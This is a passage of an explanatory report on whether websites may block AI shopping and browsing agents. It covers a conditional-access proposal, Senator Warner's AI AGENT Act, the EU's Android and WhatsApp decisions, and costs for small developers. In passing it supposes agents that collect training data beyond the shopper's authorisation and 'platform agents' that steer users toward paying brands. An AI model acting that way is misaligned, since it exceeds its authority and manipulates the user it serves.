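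Ad blockers are the most useful comparison because they also cost sites advertising income. People are free to use them, but that freedom has never obliged a site to serve them, and many news sites ask readers to switch the blocker off before they can continue. This history gives more support to a right to run an agent than to a right to have every site admit it. Similarly, the appeals court ruled that Comet's user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, but Amazon may still try to block the agent.

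*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that a marketplace may stop a shopper from lending an account to a friend but not to an AI agent, because the friend might otherwise have become a paying customer and the agent never would. But the company behind the agent might have become one, since it could reuse the pages for its other customers, as some AI companies do with fetched pages, or sell recommendations based on what it learns in the marketplace. The paper says that an agent exceeds its authority if it also gathers training data, but the shopper is unlikely to notice.

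If users had an unlimited right to send agents, the shopper would get the comparison and the marketplace would lose the full $1.02. It would probably try to recover the money by raising commissions or showing more ads to people who still shop by hand.

### Access on conditions

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (July 2026) proposes a compromise that leans towards the user. Its six writers include philosophers, a lawyer and computer scientists, and one works for the AI company Imbue. They start from a strong presumption that people may delegate to agents whatever they are entitled to do online, then add duties for both sides.

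The agent has to identify itself and show that the shopper authorised it. Web Bot Auth could do part of this, but it doesn't identify the shopper. On pages that anyone can read anonymously, the agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. In return, the marketplace has to disclose which agents it blocks and why. It may restrict them only to prevent a concrete harm, for which it needs evidence such as past incidents or safety tests. A restriction must also pass a three-part test that courts use in other areas of law:

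1. It actually helps with the problem the marketplace has named.
2. No milder restriction would solve that problem.
3. The restriction doesn't do more harm than good.

Suppose the marketplace blocks all agents and gives server load as its reason. The block passes the first part of the test because it reduces the load, but it fails the second if the marketplace could instead limit each agent to 30 pages or charge it 2 cents.

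Under the proposal, sites could also restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or stop unlawful purchases. They could keep some places, such as support groups, for humans if they gave specific reasons. In March 2026, Wikipedia banned TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that had been editing and creating articles. The paper accepts that ban, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check new work. It would not accept a ban meant to trap users' data or protect a company from competition.

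The proposal doesn't settle whether a site may count a lost ad click as a cost. It says that protecting advertising revenue "may also turn out to be illegitimate grounds" for a block, since the law already lets people use ad blockers. But in answer to the worry that agents could ruin publishers before other sources of income develop, it says that sites may still impose "cost-based restrictions". The marketplace can charge the agent 2 cents if only server costs count, but $1.02 if lost advertising counts too, and at that price many agents will stay away.

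The narrow reading is easier to defend for a marketplace, which still earns commission when somebody buys. It works badly for a news site, because a fee that covered only the cost of sending articles to agents would not help pay the journalists, who are the site's main expense.

### How a regulator could tell cost from suppression

A company that wants to exclude a competitor's agent will usually give security or cost as its reason. A regulator therefore has to examine how the restriction works, as well as the reason the company gives:

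| Evidence | Suggests real costs | Suggests suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents it affects | Any agent that loads too many pages | Every outside agent, even one that loads five |
| The marketplace's own agent | Follows the same limits | Has no limits |
| Size of the fee | Close to the 2 cents that a visit costs | So high that no agent's maker can pay |
| Timing | Follows a measured rise in traffic | Coincides with the launch of the marketplace's own agent |
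| Disclosure | The marketplace publishes the rule and its evidence | Pages fail or slow down without explanation |

No single row is conclusive. For example, a marketplace may exempt its own agent because it has tested that agent's security. The regulator could then ask whether an outside agent that passed the same tests would also be exempt.

American courts have a stricter method, the "no economic sense" test, which conduct fails if it would not be worthwhile without excluding rivals. The paper cites the medical company C.R. Bard, whose redesign of its biopsy gun did nothing except keep out other companies' needles. A marketplace that rearranged its pages only to confuse agents might also fail. But a block that saves a $1 advertising click makes economic sense even if the agent's maker isn't a competitor, so many of the blocks that advertising explains would pass the test.

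The paper describes a limited role for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The commission could act against a marketplace that advertises open access while secretly slowing agents down, because that misleads customers. It probably couldn't create a general right of access, which would need legislation.

Senator Mark Warner has proposed such a law, the AI AGENT Act. He circulated a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill in July as S. 5051. It would make covered platforms admit authorised outside agents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft applied to shopping, social media, personal finance and AI services with more than 50 million American users a month, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. These companies would have to maintain interfaces through which agents could manage users' accounts and transactions.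 If the marketplace in the example were that large, it could no longer refuse the price comparison outright, though a small shop still could.

### Agents that are loyal to their users

A shopper gains little from the right to send an agent if the agent works for someone else. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish "platform agents", which serve the companies that run them, from "agent advocates", which serve only their users. Kolt and Lazar later helped write the proposal for conditional access, which complements this paper by addressing who may enter.

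Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to be the default, because the large platforms already have the users, the data and the money. Such an agent could promote a paying brand's shoes more persuasively than an advertisement in a feed, because it could draw on years of conversations with the shopper. That history would also make it hard for the shopper to switch to another agent.

An agent advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. To make such agents possible, Kapoor and colleagues propose several measures:

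- Governments fund open AI models and affordable computing power, so that small companies don't depend on a platform's model.
- Agents and websites use shared protocols, and agents carry credentials that identify what they can do and who is accountable for them.
- Independent clearinghouses check transactions between agents for fraud and collusion, much as payment networks check card purchases.
- Competition regulators stop platforms from blocking agents that use the screen, and perhaps make platforms offer a direct connection as well.

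Another proposal would let an agent read an article before deciding whether it was worth the price. If the agent decided not to pay, it would have to provably forget the article. Publishers could then charge a few cents without making a person consider each purchase, but they would have to trust the proof.

Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections. People may prefer the convenience of an agent from Google or Meta. Nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably loyal. Earlier decentralised alternatives to large platforms often failed, and a company that starts out serving users may later decide to serve advertisers. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can work across many services, which gives people less reason to choose the largest one, and that even partial progress would reduce the harm.

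That reply answers the objection about earlier failures better than the one about companies changing course. Advertising could tempt a small company just as it tempted OpenAI. A legal duty could help. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), his bill would require agents with access to things like email and credit cards to act in a "fiduciary-like manner". They would have to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. To enforce the duty, someone would still have to examine how an agent ranks products such as shoes.

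An agent loyal only to the shopper would also make the marketplace's problem worse. It would have no reason to favour sponsored listings, so sellers would have less reason to pay for them.

### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The European Union already makes some large companies open their services to competitors' AI systems. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for firms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. One rule requires Google to give other developers free access to the Android features that its own services use.

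On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified that Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI assistants, most of them by 1 August 2027, according to its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The features include screen automation, which lets an assistant operate other apps in a hidden window while the phone's owner does something else. ByteDance needed ZTE's agreement to give the Doubao assistant a similar power, but in Europe a competitor of Google's Gemini will be able to get it on any Android phone if the owner consents.

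The price-comparing agent could then open the marketplace's app and search it. But the decision places duties on Google, not the marketplace, which could still try to keep the agent out. Another DMA rule makes gatekeepers, including Amazon's marketplace, share a user's own data with services the user authorises. This could give the agent the shopper's order history, but not other sellers' current prices.

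Critics object to the Android decision for opposite reasons. Google argues that the decision lets users bypass the security checks and give any app control of the screen, and that scammers could trick people into doing so. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that Google keeps too much control. Five of the most valuable features, including screen automation, are open only to certified assistants. Google defines the criteria, approves the outside certifiers and can suspend an assistant that it considers dangerous. The Commission refused Apple that kind of discretion in an earlier decision.

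Screen automation is dangerous enough to justify some check, but Google, which runs the check, competes with the companies that have to pass it. As safeguards, the Commission requires the conditions to be objective, bars Google from adding commercial requirements, and limits each assessment to four weeks. Google has to publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027, which will show how demanding it intends to be.

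### Meta's rules for rival assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission has intervened more forcefully against Meta, using the EU's ordinary ban on abusing a dominant position instead of the DMA. The case concerns the WhatsApp for Business API, which companies use to exchange messages with customers. AI companies had used it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants, which left only Meta AI.

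The Commission opened an investigation in December, and Italy's competition authority ordered interim measures. In March 2026 Meta let the assistants return for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This was only the Commission's second interim order since it gained its current powers in 2004, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

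Part of Meta's defence was that the assistants put technical pressure on its systems, and that companies like OpenAI would now use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the full decision, published in October, rejected the technical argument. According to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures.

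Much of the evidence resembles the "suppression" column in the table. The ban covered all outside assistants of this kind, Meta's own assistant stayed, and the fee had the same effect as the ban. The remedy, free access, is harder to reconcile with the proposal for conditional access, which would let Meta recover its real costs. Free access makes sense as a temporary measure because smaller competitors might not survive a long dispute over the right fee. Making it permanent would be harder to justify if the messages cost Meta a significant amount.

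The order can last until June 2029. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, and the appeal could succeed. In 2001, a court suspended an earlier interim order, against the data company IMS Health, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. Euronews' *UK launches investigation into Meta’s AI dominance on WhatsApp* reported on 9 December 2026 that Britain's competition authority was also investigating the same kind of restriction.

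The case would only partly help the price-comparing agent. A regulator would first have to show that the marketplace was dominant. The Commission also relied on the fact that Meta had built the connection for other companies and had previously let AI assistants use it, whereas Amazon told Perplexity to stay out before Comet launched. An assistant that chats with people on WhatsApp also raises fewer security concerns, because it doesn't enter their accounts. Meta wants Amazon to admit Muse but resists admitting other companies' assistants to WhatsApp.

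### Who can afford to enter

Conditions that look fair can still favour the largest AI companies. If an agent's maker had to spend $2 million a year to negotiate licences, pass certifications and maintain credentials, a company with 100 million users would pay 2 cents per user, while one with 10,000 users would pay $200 per user. Techdirt predicts a web in which Google, Microsoft and Meta buy access through large licensing deals, while researchers, small businesses and individual users are locked out.

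Blocking already affects archives of the web. Reddit, which sells its users' posts to AI companies, told the Internet Archive that it would block the Archive's crawler, for much the same reason as the news publishers that block it. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web have supported academic research for more than a decade, can no longer collect large parts of it. Even a modest price can stop a project like this. At 1 cent a page, 10 million pages would cost a researcher $100,000.

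Identity checks can have a similar effect without any charge for content. FSFE's *DMA* (2026) describes Google's plan to make every Android developer register, which involves a contract, a fee and proof of identity. Volunteers who write free software may be unwilling or unable to comply. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, wants the EU to keep this registration separate from access to Android's AI features.

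Publishers can reply that free access leaves nobody to pay for the content. If agents replaced all 1,000 human visits to the news site in the earlier example, the site would lose its $60. A researcher's right to copy its articles would be worth little once it stopped publishing them. Techdirt accepts that creators' concern about payment is legitimate and mentions new business models and better attribution, but doesn't show how either would replace the $60.

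Payment may not save small publishers either. Techdirt has published more than 80,000 articles but expects AI companies would pay very little for them, because each model is trained on billions of pages. Charging could also shut out small developers, while the company that collects the payments profits. Publishers might earn more from articles used in answers than from articles used in training, because there are fewer substitutes for today's news.

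Some of the harm is avoidable. If sites published one price for all buyers, small developers would not have to negotiate. Sites could admit archives and researchers for free and limit how fast they collect pages. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a researcher, and archives would have to stop AI companies from copying their collections in bulk.
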